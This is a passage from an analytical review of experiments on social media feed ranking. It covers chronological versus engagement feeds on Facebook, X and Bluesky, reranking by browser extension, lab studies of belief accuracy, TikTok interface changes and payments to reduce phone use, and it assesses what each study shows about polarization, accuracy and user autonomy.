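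The null results from Facebook and Instagram could therefore mean that the ranking never influenced political attitudes, or that it influenced them years earlier in ways that three months without it did not undo. Gauthier and colleagues think the Meta result is partly explained by users continuing to follow the same accounts after the ranking is switched off, but their evidence comes from a different platform with a more political audience. Testing the idea on Facebook would require users who had never had a ranked feed, or who had avoided it for a long time.

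Switch-off experiments can also miss effects on a whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) explores this with a model fitted to how often Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. When the researchers simulated a chronological feed for everyone, users spread their retweets over more of these accounts, and the accounts' audiences became less separate. Both changes occurred in every simulated month, while engagement fell modestly.

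The model's estimates of changes in audience separation correlated only moderately with the real changes (0.61). The model also held the posts of politicians and outlets fixed, so it leaves out how those posts might change under a different ranking. It shows how a platform-wide effect could exist alongside null results for individuals, but it does not measure opinions or accuracy.

### Lasting follows and user autonomy

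Random assignment shows that the ranking on X caused people to follow different accounts, which is evidence of a preference shift. A preference shift is not in itself a loss of autonomy, though, and people follow accounts deliberately and can unfollow them with one click.

Continuing to follow an account is weaker evidence of a considered wish to see it than choosing to follow it, because continuing requires no action. Someone who followed an activist after one striking post may stay subscribed for years without thinking about it. Gauthier and colleagues did not ask participants whether they were glad to have the new accounts in their feeds. Researchers could test this by explaining the ranking's role in what people followed and asking them which accounts they wanted to keep.

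On current evidence, the follows are better described as ordinary choices made under the ranking's influence. But they limit the control that X offered. A user who switches to the chronological feed may believe that this removes the ranking's influence, even though part of it remains in the list of followed accounts.

The reduction in time spent on Facebook and Instagram doesn't show that users regained control, because the published comparison doesn't cover whether they had wanted to spend less time there. On X, switching the ranking on or off had no significant effect on well-being.

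### Changed opinions and lost accuracy

The X experiment tested opinions, and a shift towards more conservative opinions does not show that participants became less accurately informed. For example, someone who begins to rank immigration above health care has changed priorities without necessarily believing anything false. Some attitudes towards the war in Ukraine may rest on false claims, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test participants' factual beliefs or check whether the posts shown to them were accurate.

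The demotion of news outlets is indirect evidence about information integrity. In the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), co-author Roland Hodler called it shocking that X promoted simplistic statements by activists over high-quality journalism. However, the study classified accounts by type and did not rate the quality of individual posts.

Companion experiments in the Meta project came closer to testing accuracy. One removed all reshared posts from Facebook users' feeds, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but also cut political news by more than half. Participants ended up knowing less about the news. Guess explained that more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones.

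The most direct test removed only posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them cut exposure to such sources by about 70% but had no measurable effect on any outcome specified in advance, even among people who had previously seen the most of this content. Those outcomes included belief in false claims and the ability to tell true from false, according to misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu's analysis, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026).

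Rizoiu calls the experiment good science but points out that it changed the feeds very little. It removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, and it ran while Meta's emergency measures were already reducing falsehoods for everyone. Posts from sources that fact-checkers had not flagged stayed in the feed. The experiment was also a switch-off study, so it could not detect false beliefs that participants had formed before 2020 and still held.

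## Experiments that replace the ranking

Switching a feed from ranked to chronological changes several things at once, so it can't show which features of a ranking matter. To find out, researchers need to design their own rankings and show them to real users. Several teams have done this without the platforms' help.

### Altering a live feed from outside

One method uses a browser extension, a small program added to a web browser that can change a page before it appears. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one for X. When a participant opens the For You feed, the extension intercepts the posts and sends them to the researchers' server, where a language model scores them. The server then returns them in a new order. This took about three seconds when the feed first opened. The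 control groups waited just as long, so the delay can't explain differences between groups.

An extension can access only the posts a platform has already chosen for someone. Moving a post down is easy, but to add hostile posts to a person's feed, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. The tool also works only in browsers, and Saveski told Simon Makin of *Scientific American* that phone apps are technically harder.

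Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, allows a more direct method. It publishes its code and a live stream of all public posts, known as the firehose. Anyone can use the stream to build a feed for other users. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, report roughly 40,000 of these custom feeds from 18,000 creators. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed that recommends academic papers, notes that a custom feed can show any post on the network. It also warns that the users of Bluesky, or of one particular feed, may be too unusual for the results to apply elsewhere.

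### Three feeds on Bluesky

The largest experiment of this kind on Bluesky appeared in *Nature* as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), by William Brady and colleagues. They recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users in the United States who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the November 2024 election, each participant used one of three feeds, chosen at random:

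- **Chronological:** the newest posts came first. The researchers drew them from Bluesky as a whole, not only from accounts the participant followed.
- **Engagement-based:** the software took the posts that had attracted the most reactions over the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the participant had reacted to before.
- **Diversified extremity:** the software started from the engagement-based ranking but treated political posts differently. It demoted toxic posts and authors who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and it promoted constructive posts.

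"Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion, as judged by Google's Perspective software. A formula from the pilot study shows how gentle the third ranking could be:

Score = ln(likes) × (0.965T + 1.02C) ÷ (T + C)

T is the probability that a post is toxic, C is the probability that it is constructive, and ln is the natural logarithm. A post with T = 0.8, C = 0.1 and 1,000 likes scores 6.71. A post with T = 0.05 and C = 0.75 needs about 730 likes to match it, so a toxic post could still rank first if it was popular enough. In simulated feeds of 250 posts, toxic posts made up 4.3% under the engagement ranking and 2.8% under the new one, compared with 2.9% of all posts on Bluesky. The main experiment used a different formula, which added the penalty for frequent posters.

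The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content the most. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, both were about 37% higher than in the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% higher after it.

Because the researchers built the ranking themselves, they could trace where the toxic posts came from. Posts from outside a participant's network were consistently more toxic than posts from inside it. At the peak, 15.8% of outside posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of inside posts. This suggests that a platform could noticeably reduce toxicity by recommending fewer popular posts from strangers, even if it kept ranking the rest by engagement.

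The increase after the election is harder to explain. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, partly because people were leaving X, and newcomers' posts expressed somewhat more outrage than those of established users. Random assignment keeps the comparison between feeds fair in each period, but it can't separate the election's effect from the newcomers' effect.

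The third feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based feed, but also slightly fewer constructive posts, even though its formula promoted them. Brady and colleagues trace this partly to the penalty for frequent posters, who wrote more toxic posts than other users but also more reasoned political commentary. About 10% of the posts the software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, so a feed that amplified outrage also amplified some constructive posts.

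### What Bluesky users came to believe

Every week, participants guessed how acceptable other Bluesky users would find it if they posted toxic political content. The researchers compared these guesses with the participants' own views. On a 100-point scale, users of the engagement-based feed guessed about 5 points lower than users of the chronological feed, both before and after the election. The university's press release says the engagement-based group underestimated others' disapproval, but the study's tables show they overestimated it.

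People shown the engagement-based feed judged others' tolerance slightly less accurately than people shown the chronological feed. In a model that adjusts for how often people logged in, the engagement group underestimated others' tolerance by about 3 points before the election, and the chronological group overestimated it by about 2.

Participants were much further off about how common toxic posts were. Before the election, users of the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic political content on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points. Users of the engagement-based feed overestimated it by about 4 points less, although their feed contained more of it. People's estimates evidently do not simply rise with the amount of hostility they see.

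The engagement-based feed led people to believe that their own side disliked the other side more, particularly after the election. It had no significant effect on how extreme their opinions were on issues such as abortion and gun control, where the differences were mostly within one point on a 100-point scale.

Northwestern University also reports no significant change in participants' own posting, liking or sharing. This null result is weak because, as Brady and colleagues calculated in response to a reviewer, the data could rule out only falls of more than roughly 50–70% or rises of more than 100–175% for most kinds of content. Weekly logins didn't differ between the feeds either, but the instructions required participants to log in twice a day.

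After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. That counts against the assumption that people inevitably like a calmer feed less.

### Moving partisan hostility up or down on X

Piccardi and colleagues changed one kind of content on X, a much larger platform. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything.

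After three days of recording, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group and left the others' feeds unchanged. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts from the participant's own political side.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
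| Warmth towards the other party, 0–100 (95% interval) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while scrolling, 0–100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling, 0–100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers compare the size of the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so either effect could be much smaller than estimated. But the two experiments used separate groups and moved feelings in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

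The effects were not proportional to the changes in exposure. Moving hostile posts down removed the equivalent of about 9.7% of the feed, while adding them contributed only about 2.4%, yet the effects on warmth were similar. This could be due to chance, since the estimates are imprecise, or the first few hostile posts may matter most.

The effect on how much people used X is also uncertain. The 2024 preprint reported no significant difference in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Any drop in engagement was probably small.

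### Five rankings on three platforms

A week is too short to show whether such effects last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers chose three through a competition and added two of their own. They analysed data from 9,386 American adults, each of whom saw either the platforms' normal rankings or one of the new rankings on all three sites.

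| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
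| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

Bridging-based ranking normally means favouring posts that people from opposing groups approve of. Diverse Approval comes closest of these five rankings, although it used a model's prediction of approval instead of real approval. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names scored posts on their tone.

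Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points.

The polarization result is statistically fragile. Its P-value is below 0.05, but the researchers had specified ten main outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a P-value below 0.005. The result is more credible because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. Attrition is also a concern because only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that the ranking affected who dropped out.

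Under the new rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase shows that X's own ranking was not the best possible one for keeping people on the site, possibly because it favoured replies over time spent.

Participants' reported experience on social media worsened by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD) rankings. The researchers suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones people valued. The ranking that combined bridging with less toxicity reduced polarization without a significant decline in reported experience.

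### Adding credible news

Of these experiments, Add News comes closest to testing information integrity. Its software inserted news posts matched to each person's interests until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. The demotion of news outlets on X might suggest that a platform's ranking leaves people poorly informed by crowding out news organisations. If so, restoring news should improve what they know.

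This ranking did not significantly improve participants' news knowledge, and neither did any of the others. Participants may have scrolled past the posts or already heard the main stories elsewhere, especially during a presidential election. A feed can also deliver plenty of accurate news without covering the facts tested in a quiz.

Removing news from people's feeds may affect what they know more than adding it does. In the Meta project, removing reshared posts from Facebook cut the political news participants saw by more than half, and they knew less afterward. Together, the two results suggest that feeds can affect knowledge but that extra headlines add little for people who already see some news.

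The five rankings also had no detectable effect on people's estimates of public support for political violence. Misjudging that support is a type of norm gap, so correcting such misperceptions may require more than changing which posts people see.

None of the rankings in these experiments demoted posts for being false, though Add News inserted reliable sources. The Meta experiment that removed sources flagged by fact-checkers is therefore the more direct test of how misinformation in a feed affects beliefs.

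### Hiding toxic posts

By removing unpleasant content, researchers can test whether posts people dislike make them use a platform more. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install an extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, the extension began to hide any text that software predicted at least three in ten readers would consider toxic. Participants were not told about the change.

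Over six weeks, the extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. An engagement index covering time, reactions and advertising fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Participants saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter, so a platform that hid toxic posts might lose money.

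However, participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related sites where the extension hid nothing, mostly other social media such as Reddit. Spending less time on one platform is therefore poor evidence that people regained control of their time.

Participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The Bluesky experiment found no comparable change in behaviour, perhaps because its feeds differed less in toxicity. If seeing toxic posts leads people to write more of them, hiding those posts from everyone would also reduce the number that people write.

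The drop in engagement does not mean that participants were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts, and found some evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing made no significant difference. Hateful posts may therefore attract clicks from people who would rather not see them, which is the conflict between revealed and stated preferences that critics of engagement ranking describe.

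### Exposure, attitudes and knowledge

Outside researchers have reduced the average toxicity of what people see by 73% and partisan hostility by 91%, but feelings about the other party then move by only a couple of points out of 100. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites a review of other attempts to reduce polarization that found an average change of 5.4 points. Most of those attempts were one-off exercises whose effects may fade, while a platform could apply a new ranking to all its users indefinitely.

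The small effects may also help explain why chronological feeds had no measurable effect on polarization. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by 1.4 percentage points. On X, a reduction in hostile posts about seven times as large raised warmth by 2.1 points. If the effect were proportional, Facebook's change would have raised warmth by about 0.3 points, which could easily go undetected. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different kinds of content, but it shows that Facebook's null result is compatible with hostile posts having an effect.

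The experiments provide less evidence about autonomy, because the researchers decided what the new feeds should promote. A feed with less outrage may suit most users, but replacing a company's goals with a researcher's does not give users more control. Milli and colleagues' reordering by stated preference came closer to giving them control, although nobody used the result as a working feed. On Bluesky, *Paper Skygest* suggests letting users set the weight on reposts or the diversity of content. Brady and colleagues planned to explain each feed to its users at the end of the study and offer to let them keep it. The share who accept would be a useful measure of endorsement, since they would know how the ranking works.

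### How the limits may bias the results

Browser extensions don't change phone apps, so experiments that use them probably underestimate the effects of a new ranking. Participants in the toxicity experiment estimated that they spent 61% of their Twitter time and 56% of their Facebook time on a computer. If changing the ranking for 60% of someone's viewing has an effect of 0.027 SD, changing it for all of their viewing might have an effect of 0.045 SD, assuming the effect is proportional. People could also switch to their phones to escape an altered feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked for this on Twitter and found that participants posted less from their phones. Custom feeds on Bluesky largely avoid the problem because the platform delivers them.

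The choice of participants probably biases the results in the other direction. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, so the average X user would probably have changed less. The experiments on polarization also took place during an election campaign or shortly after one, when there was more hostility to remove than usual.

Volunteers may also give the answers they think researchers want, which would exaggerate the effects on attitudes. According to The Decoder, Piccardi and colleagues' participants received $20 and knew that their feeds would change, but not how. About 74% said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience, so this bias was probably small. The effect of the samples' political make-up is harder to judge. Bluesky leans left, and 62% of participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* were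 Democrats or leaned Democratic.

None of the experiments changed the incentives of people who post. If a whole platform stopped rewarding insults, politicians might write differently, and participants' friends would also see and share less hostile posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* therefore predicts that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than its experiment did.

That seems likely at first, but creators would also learn what the new ranking rewards. Some might express the same contempt in language that the software rates as constructive, much as some of the reasoned posts on Bluesky already contained moral outrage. The short-term experiments would then overstate the lasting benefit. Finding out which effect is larger would require a test that gives creators time to adapt, such as switching the ranking for an entire country or a large, self-contained community.

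## Laboratory experiments on beliefs and sense of control

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can choose every post, fix the order, and ask people what they believe just before and just after seeing the feed. They can also keep a platform's own ranking and change only the buttons, which separates the effect of the interface from that of the ranking. Field experiments give researchers less control, since they can't determine which posts circulate that week, how carefully participants read them or what participants hear elsewhere.

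### Arguments, votes and five rankings

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen built a miniature platform to test how ranking affects beliefs (*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, 2024). They published the study again in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

In the first stage, 497 people in the United States voted on 72 short arguments, 12 on each of six topics. The researchers had paraphrased the arguments from real posts. Half the arguments supported a claim and half opposed it. Three topics were matters of opinion: whether platforms should never remove content, whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts: whether the S&P 500 share index would be lower at the end of July 2023 than six months earlier, whether that July would be the hottest on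 record, and whether Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of that month.

People could upvote an argument, downvote it or pass if they were unsure or indifferent. The probability of an upvote was 57% for an argument that matched the person's existing belief and 24% for one that didn't. Arguments that were more toxic got more votes overall.

In the second stage, 995 other people stated their belief on each topic from 0 to 100, saw three of its 12 arguments, and stated their belief again. Random assignment gave each person one of five rankings:

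- **Random:** any three arguments.
- **Engagement-based:** the arguments with the most votes, up and down combined.
- **Personalised engagement-based:** those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging-based:** those with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes.
- **Intelligence-based:** those with the most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side. The aim is to show people "inconvenient facts" that their own side tends to neglect.

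Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives vote on four invented arguments:

| Argument | Liberals: up / down / pass | Conservatives: up / down / pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 / 10 / 20 | 10 / 70 / 20 |
| B | 15 / 70 / 15 | 65 / 15 / 20 |
| C | 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| D | 20 / 20 / 60 | 50 / 30 / 20 |

A liberal reader would see B first under engagement-based ranking (165 votes), A under the personalised version (70 liberal upvotes), C under bridging (an even ratio) and D under intelligence-based ranking (50 + 60 = 110). Popularity does not affect the bridging rank, so an argument with five upvotes from each side would tie with C.

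### Measuring accuracy and consensus

For the opinion topics, Burton and colleagues measured consensus by how much the variance of people's beliefs fell. For the forecasts, they waited for the outcome and calculated two errors. Group error is the squared distance between the average belief and the truth, which is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Individual error is the average of each person's squared distance from the truth.

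The two errors can change differently. Suppose three people rate the chance of an event that doesn't happen, and a feed pushes the first and third further apart:

| | Beliefs | Average belief | Group error | Variance | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 2,500 | 600 | 3,100 |
| After | 10, 50, 90 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,067 | 3,567 |

The average squared error of individuals' estimates equals the squared error of the group's mean estimate plus the variance of the estimates. A feed that pushes people's estimates further apart therefore makes them less accurate on average, unless the group's mean moves close enough to the truth to offset the added variance.

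To compare rankings, the researchers drew 10,000 random groups of 100 people from each condition. The table shows how often a group with the column's ranking improved more than a group with the row's ranking, averaged over three topics. A figure of 50% means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: group accuracy | Intelligence-based: individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
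| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement-based | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement-based | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Personalised engagement-based ranking performed worse, on average, than every other ranking on consensus and both kinds of accuracy. Yet its readers rated the posts as more insightful than readers in any other condition did (by 0.30 to 0.71 SD), and gave them more upvotes and fewer downvotes. A platform that asked its users how insightful they found their posts would therefore not detect the ranking's effect on their beliefs.

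Readers of the ordinary engagement-based ranking found its posts the least civil and the most emotional, but it beat intelligence-based ranking on group accuracy in 83% of comparisons. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton said that the intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", but this is true only of the personalised version.

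The experiment therefore provides more evidence against showing people what their own side likes than against rewarding engagement in general. The two engagement rankings also differed in whether downvotes counted, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of personalisation. But the result fits the simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues, in which personalisation had a stronger effect than rewarding likes and shares.

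### Why the benefits varied by topic

Burton and colleagues report that the effects varied greatly by topic. One likely reason is that, except when the ranking was random, everyone with the same ranking and political side saw the same three arguments on a topic. One unusually persuasive argument could decide the result for that topic, and a different set of arguments might have reversed it.

The effect of intelligence-based ranking on accuracy also depends on which side is wrong. If conservatives underestimate the chance of a record-hot July, seeing the arguments that liberals upvoted could correct them. But the same rule shows liberals the arguments that conservatives upvoted, which could make accurate liberals less accurate.

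The results also depend partly on luck, because there were only three forecasts and participants made them by June 30, 2023, before anyone could know the outcomes. If Biden's approval rating had ended July above 44%, every feed that lowered people's estimates would have counted as misleading instead of informative. Forecasts also differ from the false claims about vaccines or elections that most misinformation research covers.

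The statistical evidence is weaker than the large number of groups makes it seem, because each condition had only about 200 people and the groups of 100 drawn from them therefore overlapped heavily. The researchers counted a hypothesis as partly supported if a ranking won more than 51% of comparisons against any alternative. For a single topic, conventional statistical significance would require about 97.5%. An average of 60% or 72% could include a clear effect on one topic, but it could also be due to chance.

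Burton and colleagues call some of the effects large, but they measured them against the standard deviation between groups, which is about a fourteenth of that between individuals. Individual accuracy was 0.82 between-group standard deviations higher under intelligence-based ranking than under personalised engagement-based ranking. If the three topics behaved alike, that would be only about 0.06 standard deviations between individuals, similar to effects in the field experiments.

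Participants also had to respond to every argument, while people using a real feed ignore most posts. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports five studies of a short video that warns people about emotionally manipulative language. The studies used Yourfeed, a research platform with a scrollable feed. Participants had to apply the lesson without prompting, and the video had limited effect. An argument that changes someone's mind in a three-post feed might likewise have little effect if they can scroll past it. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen described the rankings as "highly simplified" and the study as a first step towards real applications.

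Other laboratory work supports the narrower claim that personalisation can distort what people learn. PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* describes an experiment in which people learned about categories of items by clicking on the items' features. A recommender tracked which features each person clicked and offered items that made it easy to keep clicking the same ones. One comparison group saw random items, and another chose freely what to study. Partisan loyalty is unlikely to explain the results of such a task.

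ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* describes a series of experiments that found that people's beliefs often moved towards the views they saw repeatedly, and that mixing random content into personalised recommendations could help counter this.

### Learning what other people think

A feed can also mislead people about one another. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how outraged social media users had been when they wrote their messages, then compared these judgments with the writers' own reports. Readers consistently overestimated the outrage, and those who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated it more. In further experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the group's outrage and to believe that hostile communication was more acceptable. Some of the error therefore arises from how people read messages,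 even without ranking.

Brady and co-authors isolated the effect of ranking in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a preprint covering four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants. They built a simulated social media environment and ranked its posts by passive and active engagement. The ranking overrepresented political posts that were moral, emotional and aligned with the reader's own side, and participants overestimated how normal it was to post them. That overestimate statistically accounted for part of the increase in participants' intentions to post such content themselves.

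A bridging ranking reduced these posts but led participants to underestimate how common some of them were. Suppose 20% of a community's posts are emotional attacks. A reader who judges the community by a feed with 35% will overestimate how common attacks are, and one whose feed has 10% will underestimate it, though the second feed is more pleasant.

A referee reviewing the plan for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady's Bluesky field test, pointed out that studies of norms need a ground truth. Suppose people with an ordinary feed estimate how acceptable others find a behaviour at 60 out of 100, and people with an engagement-based feed estimate it at 70. If the true figure is 85, the engagement-based feed has made people more accurate. Part of this problem is easier in a simulated environment, where researchers can count how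 often each kind of post occurs in the whole collection.

The effect of beliefs about norms on posting is less certain than the effect of ranking on those beliefs. The researchers assigned rankings at random, but not participants' beliefs about norms, so something else about the feeds could have changed both those beliefs and participants' intentions to post. Participants also may not act on their intentions. In the Bluesky field test, the engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what participants posted.

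### The same post at different ranks

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) changed only the positions of posts, whereas Burton's and Brady's experiments changed which posts people saw. It used screenshots of r/popular, the feed Reddit shows visitors who aren't logged in. The researchers rotated the order of the ten posts in each screenshot so that every post could appear at every rank with almost the same neighbours.

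The 585 participants each saw three sets of ten posts. They had two minutes per set to select one to three posts they wanted to read more about, and they then rated six of the ten for relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. Only some participants could see how many upvotes and comments each post had.

Posts at ranks 6 to 10 had roughly 40% lower odds of selection than the same posts at rank 1. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance of selection fell by less than 40%. In the raw counts, participants selected the top post in 36% of feeds and a post in the lower half in 23%, a drop of about a third. Each step down the feed cut the odds by 6.6%, close to the position effect that D'Ignazi and colleagues found for news articles.

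Participants seemed largely unaware that a post's position affected whether they selected it. Only 4.6% named position as a reason for their selections, while 94% named content. Yet moving a post from the lower half to the top raised its odds of selection by about two thirds, more than the 40% increase associated with an interest in its topic.

Clicks partly reflect a post's position, not just how much people want to see it. Unless the ranking software corrects for this, it will overestimate how much users wanted the posts it put first.

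Rank had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made the posts seemed. It can still harm information integrity, because more people open a false post when it is ranked higher. Suppose 1,000 people see a false post, and one in ten of those who open it believe it. At the top, 360 people open it and 36 believe it, compared with 230 and 23 in the lower half.

The result on trust has a narrow scope. Of the 50 posts in the experiment, 40 were images or videos and only six were links, so many of them may have made no factual claim to doubt. Seeming exaggerated is also different from being false. Because all the posts had already reached Reddit's popular feed, the experiment can't show whether appearing there makes a post more credible. For the same reason, upvote and comment counts, which made no significant difference to selections or ratings, might matter more among posts of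 very unequal popularity.

### Tapping to play on TikTok

Monge Roffarello and De Luca changed TikTok's interface but not its ranking. Their 20 participants logged in to their own accounts on a tablet, where a browser extension could change two features. One change stopped videos from playing until the user tapped them. The other, paginated scrolling, paused the feed after a fixed number of videos until the user chose to load more.

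Every participant tried the standard version, a version with each change alone, and a version with both changes, with the order balanced across participants. A researcher ended each session after a random time between 4 and 12 minutes. Participants then estimated how long the session had lasted and completed the Sense of Agency Scale, on which a higher score means a stronger feeling of control.

| Version | Agency score | P, compared with standard | Average overestimate of session length |
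|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.56 | – | 271 seconds |
| Paginated scrolling | 4.75 | 0.222 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | below 0.001 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | below 0.01 | 187 seconds |

Tap-to-play raised the agency score by 0.69 points, or about 0.7 SD. Paginated scrolling had no significant effect, and adding it to tap-to-play brought no further gain. Participants scrolled slightly more slowly with the changes, but the difference was not significant.

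Twenty people is a very small sample, but comparing each person with themselves is more informative than comparing separate groups of ten. The effect on agency is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The time estimates are much less reliable. With tap-to-play, the average error fell by 71 seconds, but the standard deviation between people was 339 seconds. Session lengths also varied at random, and a longer session leaves more room for error.

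The participants were 21 to 28 years old and mostly recruited through university messaging groups. They could see how the versions differed, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected a tap to increase their sense of control. The scale's statements are also about feeling like the one who acts, and tap-to-play gives people more actions to perform. Someone could therefore feel more in control without having more influence over which videos TikTok recommends.

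Because the researcher ended every session, the experiment doesn't show whether either change helps people stop when they intend to. It also doesn't test engagement-based ranking, which all four versions used. It suggests that autoplay can reduce the feeling of control regardless of the ranking, so low agency in a survey of TikTok users can't be attributed entirely to the recommendations.

Participants said they preferred paginated scrolling, although it had barely improved their scores. Some said that tapping every video would spoil their absorption. One found pagination "not very annoying" and thought it slightly increased awareness of time. Monge Roffarello and De Luca therefore recommend looking for designs that support control with little effort.

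If autonomy means acting on desires one endorses, this preference deserves some weight, because participants had tried all four versions before stating it. But they had used each for only a few minutes, which was long enough to find the tapping a nuisance but too short to spend a whole evening on the app without meaning to.

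## Experiments on habit, self-control and time spent

Economists have studied weeks of ordinary phone use to learn whether people stay on an app longer than they want to, because this is hard to test in a session of a few minutes. They separate wanted from unwanted use by comparing what people do in the moment with what they would have chosen in advance. Extra time that results from temptation counts as a self-control problem. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves uses the same idea.

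Economists also look for habit formation, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. Habit isn't harmful in itself, since people also form habits like exercising. But if temptation leads to extra use today, some of that extra use persists through habit in the following weeks. Economists define addiction as the combination of temptation and habit formation.

### Payments and time limits

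*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured both habit and self-control in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

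To test for habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use below a personal benchmark, up to $150. The offer covered 20 days, so it came to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Participants learned about the offer three weeks before it began.

| Period | Change in daily use, compared with no payment |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | −5 minutes |
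| Three weeks of payments | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

Without habit formation, use should have returned to normal once the payments stopped. Use stayed lower, which suggests that habit matters, though other explanations are possible. For instance, some people may have lost touch with online contacts, or the recommenders may have served a less appealing feed because they had less recent data.

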